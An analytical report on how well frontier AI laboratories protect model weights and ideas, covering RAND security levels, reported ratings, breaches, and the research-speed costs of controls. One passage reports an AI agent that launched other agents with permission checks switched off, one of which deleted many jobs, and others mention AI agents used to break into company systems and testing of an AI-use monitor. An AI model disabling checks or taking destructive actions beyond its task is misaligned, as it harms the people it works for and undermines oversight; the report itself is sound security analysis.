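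SL5 has no recommended team size. It adds a dedicated group that searches for zero-days, and physical protection and counterintelligence support for senior officials and anyone who handles sensitive material. Wages are unlikely to be the main expense. Even 1,000 security employees, as many as the attackers in RAND's strongest class, would cost $300 million a year at $300,000 each, while the secure data centres that Sella Nevo proposes would cost tens of billions of dollars to build.

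## How far companies fall short, and whether size explains it

OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have reached the levels where security might cost billions. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed both companies at or slightly below level 3 on RAND's scale. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to Protothema, a Greek news site.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, was harsher, saying they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what is needed against China (reprinted in Free Press Journal, 2026). Rosen now directs research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories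 "could do a lot more".

Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies Protothema reports. Reuters could not verify the story, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

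The press accounts don't name the assessors or describe their method, so "slightly below" is hard to interpret. RAND's August 2026 version of SL3 has 262 controls. A company that met 249 of them would meet 95 percent, but the missing 13 might be overdue paperwork or might include the rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The assessors may also have used the shorter 2024 version.

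If the rating is roughly right, both laboratories follow most of industry best practice in protecting their weights. The OpenAI employees' complaints of lax security could still be accurate, because RAND's levels only describe how well a company protects its weights. The same company may protect its code, internal messages and salary records much less carefully.

The reported ratings cover only two companies, both young laboratories. Without a rating for Google or Microsoft by the same assessors, the ratings can't show whether a larger or older firm does better.

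### What Anthropic says it can't stop

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's risk report for February to July 2026, summarizes the appendix on weight security. Anthropic still protects its weights to the ASL-3 standard, which does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that combine several zero-days. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

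If Anthropic is right that every AI company shares its weakness against states, size does not explain the shortfall, because Google DeepMind falls short too despite belonging to one of the world's largest technology firms. But Anthropic can't inspect Google's defences, and it has an interest in saying that others share its weakness. The claim does agree with RAND's 2024 judgement that nobody could yet reach SL5.

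Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences. It also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes off other ways of getting at a model's abilities, such as training a rival model on its answers.

The report lists ten controls on the weights. Some go beyond SL2, including two-person approval for access and limits on how fast data can leave. Others are more basic, such as hardware security keys and central monitoring. Anthropic also makes privileged cloud users log in again every hour, while RAND's example for SL2 has people in direct contact with the weights do so every 60 seconds. The two rules may cover different actions, but a laboratory can have some SL3 measures while falling short of SL2 elsewhere.

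Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, and according to ai.rud.is, the public version doesn't identify which six. Hiding the caveats is sensible, since a list of weaknesses would help a thief. But it also prevents outsiders from telling whether a control covers every system or only most of them, which is the difference between complete and partial SL2.

The incidents in the report are more informative. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents from the damage. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to check. It has since added controls that would probably have prevented this, although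 its automated monitoring still does not cover every employee on sensitive clusters.

In another incident, a few outside contractors working for data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this access stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and closed it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

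RAND's SL2 is supposed to eliminate blind spots like these, and this company can afford the staff to look for them. One of Anthropic's listed goals is an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious insiders. The blogger thezvi judges in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company is not close to meeting all the goals on the list.

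Some of this may have improved since August. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in a 30 November essay that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Isolated clusters are a real advance if the isolation is strict. The vulnerability count is harder to judge, because Anthropic could have had unusually many flaws, searched unusually well, or counted every outdated program on every machine. It would be more useful to know how many vulnerabilities are still open and how long the serious ones stayed open.

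### Scores for what companies publish

Several groups have compared many companies at once, but they score public documents. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) used a detailed rubric to score what 16 companies had publicly disclosed about promises they made from 2023 onwards. On the promise to invest in cybersecurity and insider protections for unreleased model weights, the average score was 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 percent.

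Only six of the 16 were young AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI). The other ten were older firms, including Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Even if all six young companies scored zero, five older firms did too, so young companies were not the only ones that said nothing about weight security.

A company that scores zero can still have security. Google has published papers for years about rebuilding its network, but whether they earn points depends on the rubric, not on how well the network works. A software firm such as Salesforce may also have few model weights worth stealing. OpenAI scored highest across all the promises, at 83 percent, although according to Reuters, OpenAI employees had been warning about the company's security for years.

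SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how companies manage risk. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic received 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22 and Google DeepMind 20. Later that year, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them between 8 and 35 percent. Security is only part of what these scores cover. A company can also earn points by writing down who is responsible for a risk, which is useful but does not itself secure the company's systems.

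In SaferAI's July ratings, the two young laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored higher than the two large firms, but this doesn't show that their weights are safer. Both discuss AI risk more than most companies do, partly because they were founded with safety as a stated aim, so they have more documents to score. Caution can also lower a company's score, because SaferAI can't credit details that Anthropic redacts to avoid helping thieves.

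### Leaked keys at private AI companies

Small startups rarely appear in these studies, and the best-known evidence about them comes from Wiz, a company that sells security products. Wiz searched GitHub for secrets, such as access keys, exposed by companies on the Forbes AI 50, a yearly list of leading private AI firms. In November 2025, it reported that it had confirmed leaks at 65 percent of the companies, and that some of the leaks could have exposed training data or private models.

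Sixty-five percent of 50 companies is not a whole number, so Wiz either rounded loosely or counted fewer than 50. The list includes OpenAI and Anthropic alongside much smaller companies, so the figure does not describe small startups alone. Wiz gave two examples that bear on size. A company with only 14 members on GitHub and no public code of its own had leaked a secret, while one with 28 members and 60 public code repositories had not.

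A yes-or-no count also makes larger companies look worse. If each programmer has a 1 percent chance of leaking a key in a given year, a startup with 50 programmers has about a 40 percent chance of at least one leak, and a firm with 1,000 is almost certain to have one, even though its programmers are no more careless. Leaks per programmer and the number of days it takes to cancel a leaked key would be fairer measures. Wiz also had no comparison group of older firms.

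Wiz sells tools that find exposed secrets, so it profits from alarm about them. That doesn't make its finding false, because whether a leaked key works is a matter of fact. But it is a reason to ask what the keys gave access to, since one might open an unused test account and another a whole model.

Wiz said that almost half of its warnings either failed to reach the company or received no answer, and that many companies had no official way to receive them. An email address that somebody checks every morning costs very little, so the lack of one suggests that nobody at those companies had the job of reading security warnings.

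### Break-ins and leaks at four companies

In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron got into OpenAI's internal systems through its developer community forum, according to Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026). CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* reports that they accessed an employee's ChatGPT account. Hacktron says it then reached OpenAI's internal code repository (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI thanked the researchers, narrowed the permissions involved and paid them $6,500.

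In October, the startup Cathedral reported that it had entered Anthropic's systems through business software from outside suppliers. According to Cathedral's draft report, its AI agents found routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access only to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said that these held contact details for some customers and partners, and that Cathedral did not reach code, model weights or customers' conversations.

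The two companies also disagree about how serious this was. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the testing programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Both had money at stake. Cathedral sells security services, had raised $160 million and had contracts with at least three federal agencies (24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*). Anthropic was less than a month from selling shares to the public.

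Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI startup Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He said connections to outside applications were a problem for the whole industry, but that Anthropic could have handled its suppliers better. His view deserves more weight than Cathedral's or Anthropic's, although he may not be neutral about Anthropic because Cognition also works in AI.

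Large firms have lost valuable material too. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with companies in China. At Microsoft, AI researchers who meant to share some training data accidentally made 38 terabytes public, including backups of two employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal messages. Wiz found the exposure in 2023, and Microsoft said no customer data was involved.

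| Company | Who got in, or what went wrong | How long it took or lasted | How the company found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside researchers | Under 72 hours from first discovery to the code | The researchers reported it |
| Anthropic | Outside researchers | Under 12 hours, after days of trying Anthropic's own software | Its monitoring noticed some of the activity before the report, Anthropic says |
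| Google | An employee | About a year of copying, from May 2022 | Its own investigation, in December 2023 |
| Microsoft | An accident | Nearly three years, from 2020 | Wiz reported it |

The cases at the large firms lasted far longer, but the durations are a poor comparison because Hacktron and Cathedral wanted to be noticed, and they reported what they found. A spy who used the same routes would have kept quiet, and nobody knows how long OpenAI or Anthropic would have taken to notice one.

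The time the researchers needed is more useful for judging these systems against SL2. RAND expects SL2 to stop one capable person with several weeks and $10,000. If three people at Hacktron had worked on OpenAI for three full days, that would total nine working days, well within that limit. Cathedral's budget is unknown, but running AI agents for twelve hours, plus a few days of failed attempts, is not a large operation either. The systems they reached therefore probably fell short of SL2, although SL2 is only meant to stop most such attackers, and both teams may have been more skilled than RAND's lone professional.

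Neither team reached model weights, which fits the idea that the laboratories protect them much better than everything else. That priority is reasonable, but it leaves research ideas exposed, including any in Slack discussions about advanced models.

Ding was an insider, so Google could have had every SL2 measure in place and still lost those documents. Microsoft's accident was a more basic failure. Somebody shared too much, and no routine check caught it for almost three years, even though Microsoft sells security products and employs thousands of specialists. This makes it hard to argue that a large, mature security organization is enough to close basic gaps.

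### Why counting cases misleads

Four cases can't show which kind of company is safer, and forty collected the same way might not either. The public hears about a theft only if the company detects it and somebody then discloses it. Both steps depend on the company's size. A large firm has people watching its network, and a publicly traded company may have to tell investors about a serious breach. A startup may never notice a theft, and if it does, few newspapers will report it. The example below uses invented numbers.

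| Invented example | Large firm | Small startups, as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Serious thefts in ten years | 10 | 10 |
| Share that the company detects | 60 percent | 10 percent |
| Share of those that become public | 50 percent | 20 percent |
| Thefts the public hears about | 3 | 0.2 |

The startups suffered exactly as many thefts here but look 15 times safer, mostly because they detect fewer of them. Better monitoring would therefore make their record look worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights, which is only mildly reassuring because thefts can go undetected.

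Headcount also distorts the record. Suppose that one employee in 50,000 steals secrets each year. A firm of 100,000 people would have two thieves a year, a laboratory of 3,000 would have one about every 17 years, and a startup of 50 would have one every thousand years. Google would have a case like Ding's long before a startup did, even if Google's defences against insiders were much better. However, a particular document may be exposed to more potential thieves at a startup where all 50 people can open everything than at a large firm that shows it to a team of 20.

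Researchers also choose their targets. A security startup gets worldwide press coverage for breaking into OpenAI or Anthropic, but little for breaking into an unknown company. Failed attempts usually go unreported, so nobody knows how many teams tried to break into Google in 2026 and gave up. Even successful attempts against large firms often get little attention. Google said it paid almost $12 million to more than 600 outside researchers in 2024 for reporting flaws, and hardly any of those flaws became international news.

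### A fairer comparison

The most direct way to settle the question would be to give the same testers the same time, money and target at companies of each kind, and to publish every result, including the failures. Results would not be comparable if the testers broke into a personnel system at one company and attacked the model weights at another. Companies have already allowed parts of this. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A comparison would need the same three-week test at Google and at a 50-person startup, which has not been done.

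Even a fair test would need many companies. Suppose testers could break into 80 percent of startups and 50 percent of large firms. With ten of each, they would expect eight successes against five, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 40 of each, they would expect 32 against 20, which would be fairly convincing. But fewer than 40 large technology firms have frontier models, so a simple count of break-ins will probably never show whether those firms are more secure than startups.

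A study that took measurements inside each company would need fewer companies, because measurements give more information than yes-or-no answers. Assessors could check what share of machines meet RAND's patching deadlines, how many people can open a sensitive file they don't need, and how many hours the security team takes to notice a simulated theft. Separate results would be much more useful than one overall score, because a startup might do well on the first two measures and badly on the third if it has few machines but nobody monitoring them at night.

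Any measured difference between Google and a typical startup could still come from size, age or money, because Google is large, old and rich while the startup is small, young and short of cash. Including OpenAI and Anthropic, which are young but rich, would help separate these explanations. If they did as well as Google on the same measurements, youth would do little to excuse weak security, and if they did no better than startups, more money would probably not fix it.

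Following one company as it grows would also help. Anthropic could publish how quickly it patched its machines when it had 500 employees and how quickly it patches them now. The US defence certification programme allows another comparison because its assessors check contractors of very different sizes against the same 110 requirements. Pass rates by company size would show how much small firms struggle with ordinary security, though not how well anyone protects model weights.

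## How much research speed security costs

Even a laboratory that can afford more security staff can't recover the time its researchers spend waiting. Security slows research by limiting who may work with the weights, requiring approval for actions, keeping teams from sharing ideas, and moving work to isolated networks where ordinary software won't run. Encryption also uses computing power, and repairing defences takes engineers away from other work.

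Most of the slowdown in research begins above SL2. The table lists the rules researchers would notice most, drawn from RAND's benchmark for protecting model weights and the benchmark for protecting research ideas by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

| Level | New rules | What a researcher notices |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Hardware keys for sensitive actions; no access from machines with overdue updates; security review of new suppliers; sensitive research only for teams that need it | Small interruptions, and some waiting for new tools |
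| SL3 | Restricted ways of using the weights; two approvals for changes to sensitive code; security review before sensitive actions; formal compartments | Regular waiting, and some experiments that need new software |
| SL4 | A wait of about 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights; limits on all outgoing data; approved software only; confidential computing | Quick experiments on the weights become difficult |

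Slower research is a weak excuse for lacking SL2. The whole development team may still work with the weights at that level, and touching a hardware key takes perhaps five seconds. A researcher who does this 30 times a day loses two and a half minutes, or about half a percent of an eight-hour day. Someone who touched the key every minute would lose 40 minutes a day, but few people work directly with the weights all day.

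### Waiting for approval

At SL3, at least two people must approve each change to sensitive code, and security staff review sensitive actions before anyone carries them out. If, for example, a researcher needed two approvals a day and waited ten minutes for each, they would lose 20 minutes, or about 4 percent of an eight-hour day. Across 1,000 researchers, the lost time would equal the work of about 42 people.

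The real loss could be smaller, because a researcher can answer email while waiting, or larger, because it takes time to get back into a hard problem. It also depends heavily on whether an approver is available. A request sent at six in the evening may wait until morning while the chips reserved for the experiment sit idle. RAND itself warns that the security reviews "may introduce a significant delay". Some of this waiting already happens at companies where programmers review one another's code, such as Anthropic.

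Delays add up fastest when each step depends on the one before. At SL4, changes to certain code must wait 24 hours before taking effect, which gives colleagues time to notice and block a malicious one. An engineer who needs five attempts to fix a fault in that code would take a week to do an afternoon's work. But the code should be short and rarely change, so the rule would seldom affect most researchers.

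### Experiments that no longer fit

SL3 also makes some experiments harder. Nobody may read the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. According to RAND, many existing workflows break this rule, including those that use popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. A laboratory would have to rewrite these tools or find somewhere else to use them.

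RAND offers three alternatives. In one, the security team approves a small set of operations. A researcher who wants to train a model further could send in data, receive the output of the model's last layer and send back corrections, without seeing the weights. The team has to choose the operations carefully, because an engineer could extract the weights even through a tool that scores the model, if it accepts any formula the user supplies.

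Alternatively, researchers can run any code they like in a protected environment that limits how much data comes out, or work freely on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND considers the isolated room promising for the most flexible work, but it costs more and is harder to provide for many people. Computers there can't download missing software, so someone has to bring it in by an approved route. At SL5, most research on the weights would have the same inconvenience because the network would be air-gapped.

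A laboratory would probably use all three. Routine training could go through the approved operations, so that only people with unusual needs would use the protected environment or the room. How much security slows research would then depend on how many people have such needs, and RAND's experts could not agree on that number.

### How many people need access

Some of the experts wanted only a few dozen people to have access to the weights. Those people would have to run, for everyone else, any experiments that the approved operations can't handle. Suppose 300 researchers each need two hours of this work a week, or 600 hours in total. Thirty authorized people working 40 hours a week have 1,200 hours, so the work would take half their time. If each researcher needed ten hours, the total would be 3,000 hours and the thirty could not keep up.

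In this example, RAND's SL3 limit of 100 people for access with restricted output would allow 4,000 hours, enough for either case. The stricter limit might still be justified in the easier case, but it would occupy 15 skilled people. It would also discourage researchers from trying an odd idea on the spot, since they would first have to explain it to someone else.

The experts may therefore have disagreed partly because they pictured different work. Unrestricted access to the weights seems more necessary if researchers study a model's internals than if they mainly use the finished model. A laboratory could find out which kind of work its researchers do by recording for a month who opens the weights and why.

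### Slow connections

The experts also disagreed about how much limits on outgoing data would disrupt normal work. A thief could copy a 2-terabyte model in about 27 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, but a limit of 100 kilobytes a second would extend that to about 231 days.

Such a limit may barely slow researchers, because they mostly need to take out results, such as charts and logs. A connection of 100 kilobytes a second can carry 8.6 gigabytes a day. If 200 researchers each take out 10 megabytes a day, they use 2 gigabytes, less than a quarter of that. They can still bring in large amounts of data, since the limit applies only to what leaves.

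RAND's own examples are much stricter. For this model, the suggested SL4 limit of 5 percent of the weights' size per year comes to about 3 kilobytes a second. The 200 researchers would then have about 1.4 megabytes each per day, which is plenty for text but not for many images. An example for SL3 allows one server to send out 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 65,000 words. (RAND describes this as about 100 bits a second, but it is nearer 900, so an engineer should check the units before buying a cable.)

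Some research produces far more data. Interpretability researchers, for example, may want to save the numbers a model computes as it reads. If a model produced 3 megabytes of data for every word, a connection of 100 kilobytes a second would take 30 seconds to send out the data for one word. The researchers would have to do their analysis inside the protected area and take out only the conclusions. That is feasible if their software runs there, but the software would again need approval.

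Data limits would probably do little harm to a laboratory that moves its analysis inside first, as some experts expected, but the severe harm that others expected is probable if the laboratory installs the slow cable and changes nothing else.

### Checking the answers instead

A company that sells access to its model can't use a connection that slow, because it has to send answers to its customers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note that such companies often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day. An intruder who controlled a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the answers instead of slowing the connection.

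A language model chooses each word partly at random, using a starting number called a seed to generate the randomness. Given the same model, prompt and seed, a second computer that the company trusts should nearly always choose the same word. Some words will differ even without tampering, because chips round numbers slightly differently. Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely each word is given these rounding differences, and flag answers that are too unlikely. To avoid being flagged, a thief hiding data in the answers must stay within the small variation that rounding could explain.

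On a model with 30 billion parameters (individual weights), the method cut the information a thief could hide by more than 99.5 percent, making theft more than 200 times slower. Stealing a 1-terabyte model from servers that send out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

Checking a model's answers would do little to slow researchers. It can happen on separate machines, so it doesn't slow the ones that serve customers. A model processes a finished answer three to ten times as fast as it generates one, so checking every answer would add roughly a tenth to a third to the computing time. Rinberg and colleagues call the extra cost minimal, but that depends on how many of its answers a company checks.

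The method has not yet been tested on a frontier model; the largest model in the tests had 30 billion parameters. Two hundred days may also be too optimistic. A thief who needed only a compressed part of the model, one-sixteenth the size of the full file, could steal it in about 13 days. Still, the proposal suggests that some of the apparent conflict between security and speed comes from crude security measures. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, intend the method for companies moving from SL3 to SL4.

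### What encryption costs on recent chips

Confidential computing slows chips more than people, so the slowdown is easier to measure. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with the protection on and off on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Both work at Confidential.ai, which probably has an interest in reporting a small slowdown. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a single chip of the previous generation for Mozilla's Anonym.

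| Test | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|
| B200 chips running a model, well configured | About 1 to 3 percent |
| B200 chips running a model, standard software settings | 30 to 40 percent |
| Eight B200 chips training a model | 10 to 13 percent |
| One H100 chip running a model | 15 to 17.5 percent less text; 22 to 28 percent longer wait for the first word |

Wang and colleagues report output losses of 17.7 and 21.1 percent for their two models, but they calculate these as a share of the slower speed, whereas the table uses normal speed. They advise companies with similar machines to reserve 15 to 25 percent extra capacity at first and then test their own workload. With the protection on, the larger model also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous users, so a company that tested only with few users could buy too few chips.

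The gap between 3 and 40 percent on the B200 comes largely from software. Every instruction the main processor sends to the AI chip passes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that sent about 181 instructions for each step of generating text, and with the protection on, a step took 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the whole sequence and sent it as one instruction, the protection made a step only 4 percent longer. A laboratory with good engineers can make that kind of change, but a startup that uses the standard software may have to accept the larger slowdown or wait until somebody improves it.

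Training slows down more because the chips constantly exchange results, and the protection encrypts that traffic too. Researchers had expected this. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) identified the traffic between chips as a bottleneck, using experiments that had to imitate the encryption in software to study several chips at once.

A slowdown of 10 to 13 percent would lengthen a 90-day training run by roughly 9 to 13 days unless the laboratory added chips. If the laboratory spent $10 billion a year on training, a 10 percent slowdown would cost it about $1 billion, more than 20 times the $45 million that a 150-person security team might cost. The slowdown for a real frontier model could be quite different, because Asad and Grunseid trained models of about 40 billion parameters on one machine and did not measure traffic between machines,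 and a frontier run needs a huge amount of it. RAND describes confidential computing mainly as protection for a model in use, so a laboratory might protect training in another way.

The percentages leave out some of the ways security hinders engineers. Nvidia's protected mode disables detailed timing and profiling tools because they could leak secrets, but engineers use those tools to find out why a program is slow. RAND's rule that the protected part of the chip may run only audited and signed code suits a finished product much better than an experiment a researcher has just thought of.

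### Ideas that stay inside one team

Protecting ideas interferes with collaboration more than protecting weights does, mainly because people can use a model without seeing its weights but have to know an idea to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for ideas than for weights at the two highest security levels, because protecting conversations, documents and people restricts much more of the working day.

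At level 3, each compartment has a list of authorized people, its own nondisclosure agreement and a formal name or code word, and the company monitors what passes between compartments. Researchers may not use their own devices for AI research, and software controls what they can copy or capture from their screens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that these constraints are no stricter than those security-conscious defence contractors already accept.

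Level 4 also affects people's private lives. Staff may work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and they must follow strict rules on foreign travel, report certain relationships and submit publications for review. Level 4 bans AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. A frontier laboratory could presumably run its own model instead, but a startup that rents its coding assistant would have to give it up or run a weaker one itself.

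At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this is particularly hard in AI, where researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

If a company divides twelve teams into three compartments of four, the number of pairs of teams that could exchange ideas falls from 66 to 18, a 73 percent reduction. Many of the separated pairs would have had nothing useful to tell each other. But a team that doesn't hear about another team's failed experiment may spend a month repeating it.

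Secrecy is especially hard to justify for ideas that soon go out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only a few weeks. If an idea is worth a six-week lead and compartments keep other teams from using it for three weeks, the company gives up half the benefit to protect the rest. A compartment makes much more sense for an idea that would stay valuable for three years.

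A company can also choose different security levels for different kinds of property. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for ideas. This would remove most of the barriers to conversation among researchers, but it would leave the ideas poorly protected against a dishonest colleague. The arrangement makes sense if the company expects thieves to target mainly the weights.

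These expectations come from a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts, not from measurements of research speed. The experts' backgrounds influenced which measures they thought worthwhile. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted the value of soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray signals, while most from intelligence agencies thought them essential for defending against states. People who have carried out or investigated the spying that these measures guard against know better whether it works, but they may know less about how much working in a sealed room hinders an AI researcher.

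### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

By July 2025 OpenAI was using "information tenting" for some of its most sensitive work, which meant that only employees formally admitted to a project could discuss it, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, which quotes the Financial Times. The company also installed fingerprint scanners and developed sensitive projects, including its 2024 model o1, in isolated, offline environments. OpenAI had been developing the restrictions for months, but stepped them up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular breach.

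City AM reports that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. The RAND experts expected this kind of harm, but the newspaper's account is second-hand and gives no figures. Employees complained about the shared code repository, so the tents evidently did not cover everything. OpenAI may have accepted the drawbacks of secrecy only for a few important projects.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took many of the people they needed for security from product work. Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development at OpenAI and had taken charge of securing its internal systems, reassigned a quarter of the production engineers in August, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Anthropic had moved about 150 engineers from product work that spring.

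Using product engineers for security work reduces the disruption to research but delays features for customers. Some disruption remains, since Anthropic also had to borrow researchers from model training. In August 2026, after security incidents involving its own AI agents, OpenAI paused internal work on a new model wherever that work did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters.

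### The time that weak security costs

The pause at OpenAI supports the opposite argument, that a laboratory with weak security eventually loses time too. If a serious incident stops work for two weeks at a laboratory whose staff work 48 weeks a year, they lose about 4 percent of their working time, the same share as two ten-minute approvals every day would take. Approvals that reliably prevented one such pause a year would therefore save as much time as they took.

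Few laboratories should expect a two-week pause every year, and no set of approvals prevents every incident. But some pauses could be longer. An eight-week pause would take up about 17 percent of the year, so the 4 percent lost to approvals would be justified if they removed a one-in-four chance of such a pause. Hardware keys, which take up half a percent, would save as much time as they use if they removed a one-in-eight chance of a two-week pause. Even a manager who cares only about speed should therefore want the measures that take little time, while the case for SL3 depends more on how likely and how long the pauses are.

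The comparison leaves out the work researchers can still do during a pause, such as writing up results or planning experiments, which reduces the time lost. It also leaves out the hurried repairs an incident can force, which add to the lost time and go on long after the pause.

Some security measures also save time in ordinary work. At SL3, RAND wants companies to keep a protected master copy of important software and compare the running version with it often. A mismatch may come from a break-in or from a simple mistake that would otherwise take days to find. The answer checks that Rinberg and colleagues propose would also catch server faults.

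Security still takes some time away from research. If only foreign spies want to steal a model, and they do it quietly without breaking anything, weak security may never cause a pause. The laboratory would lose its advantage but no working time, and a manager who watched only the pace of research would see no problem. The argument that security prevents lost time is strongest for disruptive incidents such as sabotage, ransomware and runaway AI agents.

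### What a laboratory would need to measure

Chip tests measure computing speed, while the RAND reports give experts' expectations about security's effects on people. To find out how security affects research, a laboratory would need to record how long approvals take, how long it takes to get from an idea to a first result, and how often teams unknowingly repeat each other's work. It would also need to count the days it loses to incidents and repairs, so that it could assess how much time the controls save as well as how much they take.

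A company could measure how a new security rule affects research speed by introducing it first in randomly chosen teams and comparing them with the rest. Comparing the year before the rule with the year after would be misleading, because the models, staff and AI tools also change in that time. Randomly choosing teams would work for approvals and restricted interfaces, but it would be harder for compartments, because closing off one team also affects the teams that used to talk to it.

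A loss of 4 percent would be hard to detect without such a test. If the number of experiments a team finishes varies from week to week by about 30 percent of the average, a laboratory would need roughly 900 team-weeks with the rule and 900 without it to have a good chance of detecting the loss. With 80 teams, half of them under the new rule, that would take about five months. Some of the data should already exist, because SL2 requires a company to log every sensitive interaction.

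## Whether law, public help or AI tools would change the choice

Even a laboratory that knew exactly how much research time security takes could refuse to give up that time if its rivals didn't do the same. A law could make all of them accept the same loss. Governments could also do some of the security work, and AI tools could make some of it cheaper. How much these measures would help depends on whether the company is a startup of 50 people, a rich young laboratory or a firm like Google.

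### Rules in other industries

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared US security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. They found that the bodies that made these rules believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. For example, more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, and the site's owner would bear only part of the harm from an attack. On the grid and in card payments, one careless company can endanger all the others. The rules for contractors are a weaker precedent because the government was mainly protecting its own data.

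AI increasingly resembles the chemical industry in that much of the damage from a security failure would fall on outsiders, who don't set the firms' security budgets. In December 2026, US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some of the encryption protecting banks and government communications, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. The National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, although officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread (Daily Sabah). An adversary that stole this work could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data, World Journal reports. Banks and governments would suffer most of that damage.

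Mitch and colleagues identify four things that such rules need. The table gives an example of what went wrong when each was weak.

| What the rules need | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Leaders with enough authority and staff | The number of US health-privacy investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose |
| Clear and current security requirements | Officials left their cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites unrevised for more than a decade |
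| Checks on whether companies comply | Defence contractors vouched for themselves, and a 2019 audit found some without multifactor login |
| Penalties or rewards that matter | Some electricity companies ignored parts of a voluntary standard until Congress allowed penalties in 2005 |

The study is better evidence of how rules fail than of how much they help. Mitch and colleagues could not say which approach works best because there is too little public data on the security of the regulated companies. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025, but few of them worked at AI laboratories at the time.

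### Removing the penalty for going first

In the earlier invented example, a security programme would gain the company $70 million before counting the $400 million in sales lost by delaying the next model by a month. If a law delayed every rival by a month as well, customers would have no newer model to switch to, and many would buy later. The company would gain overall if the law prevented more than about four-fifths of the lost sales.

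That is plausible if the law covers every serious competitor, but much less so if a strong Chinese rival can ignore it. Mitch and colleagues list this among the risks of strict rules. Companies also have to believe that their rivals will comply. A company that expects others to cheat still has the same reason to cheat, so independent inspections are essential.

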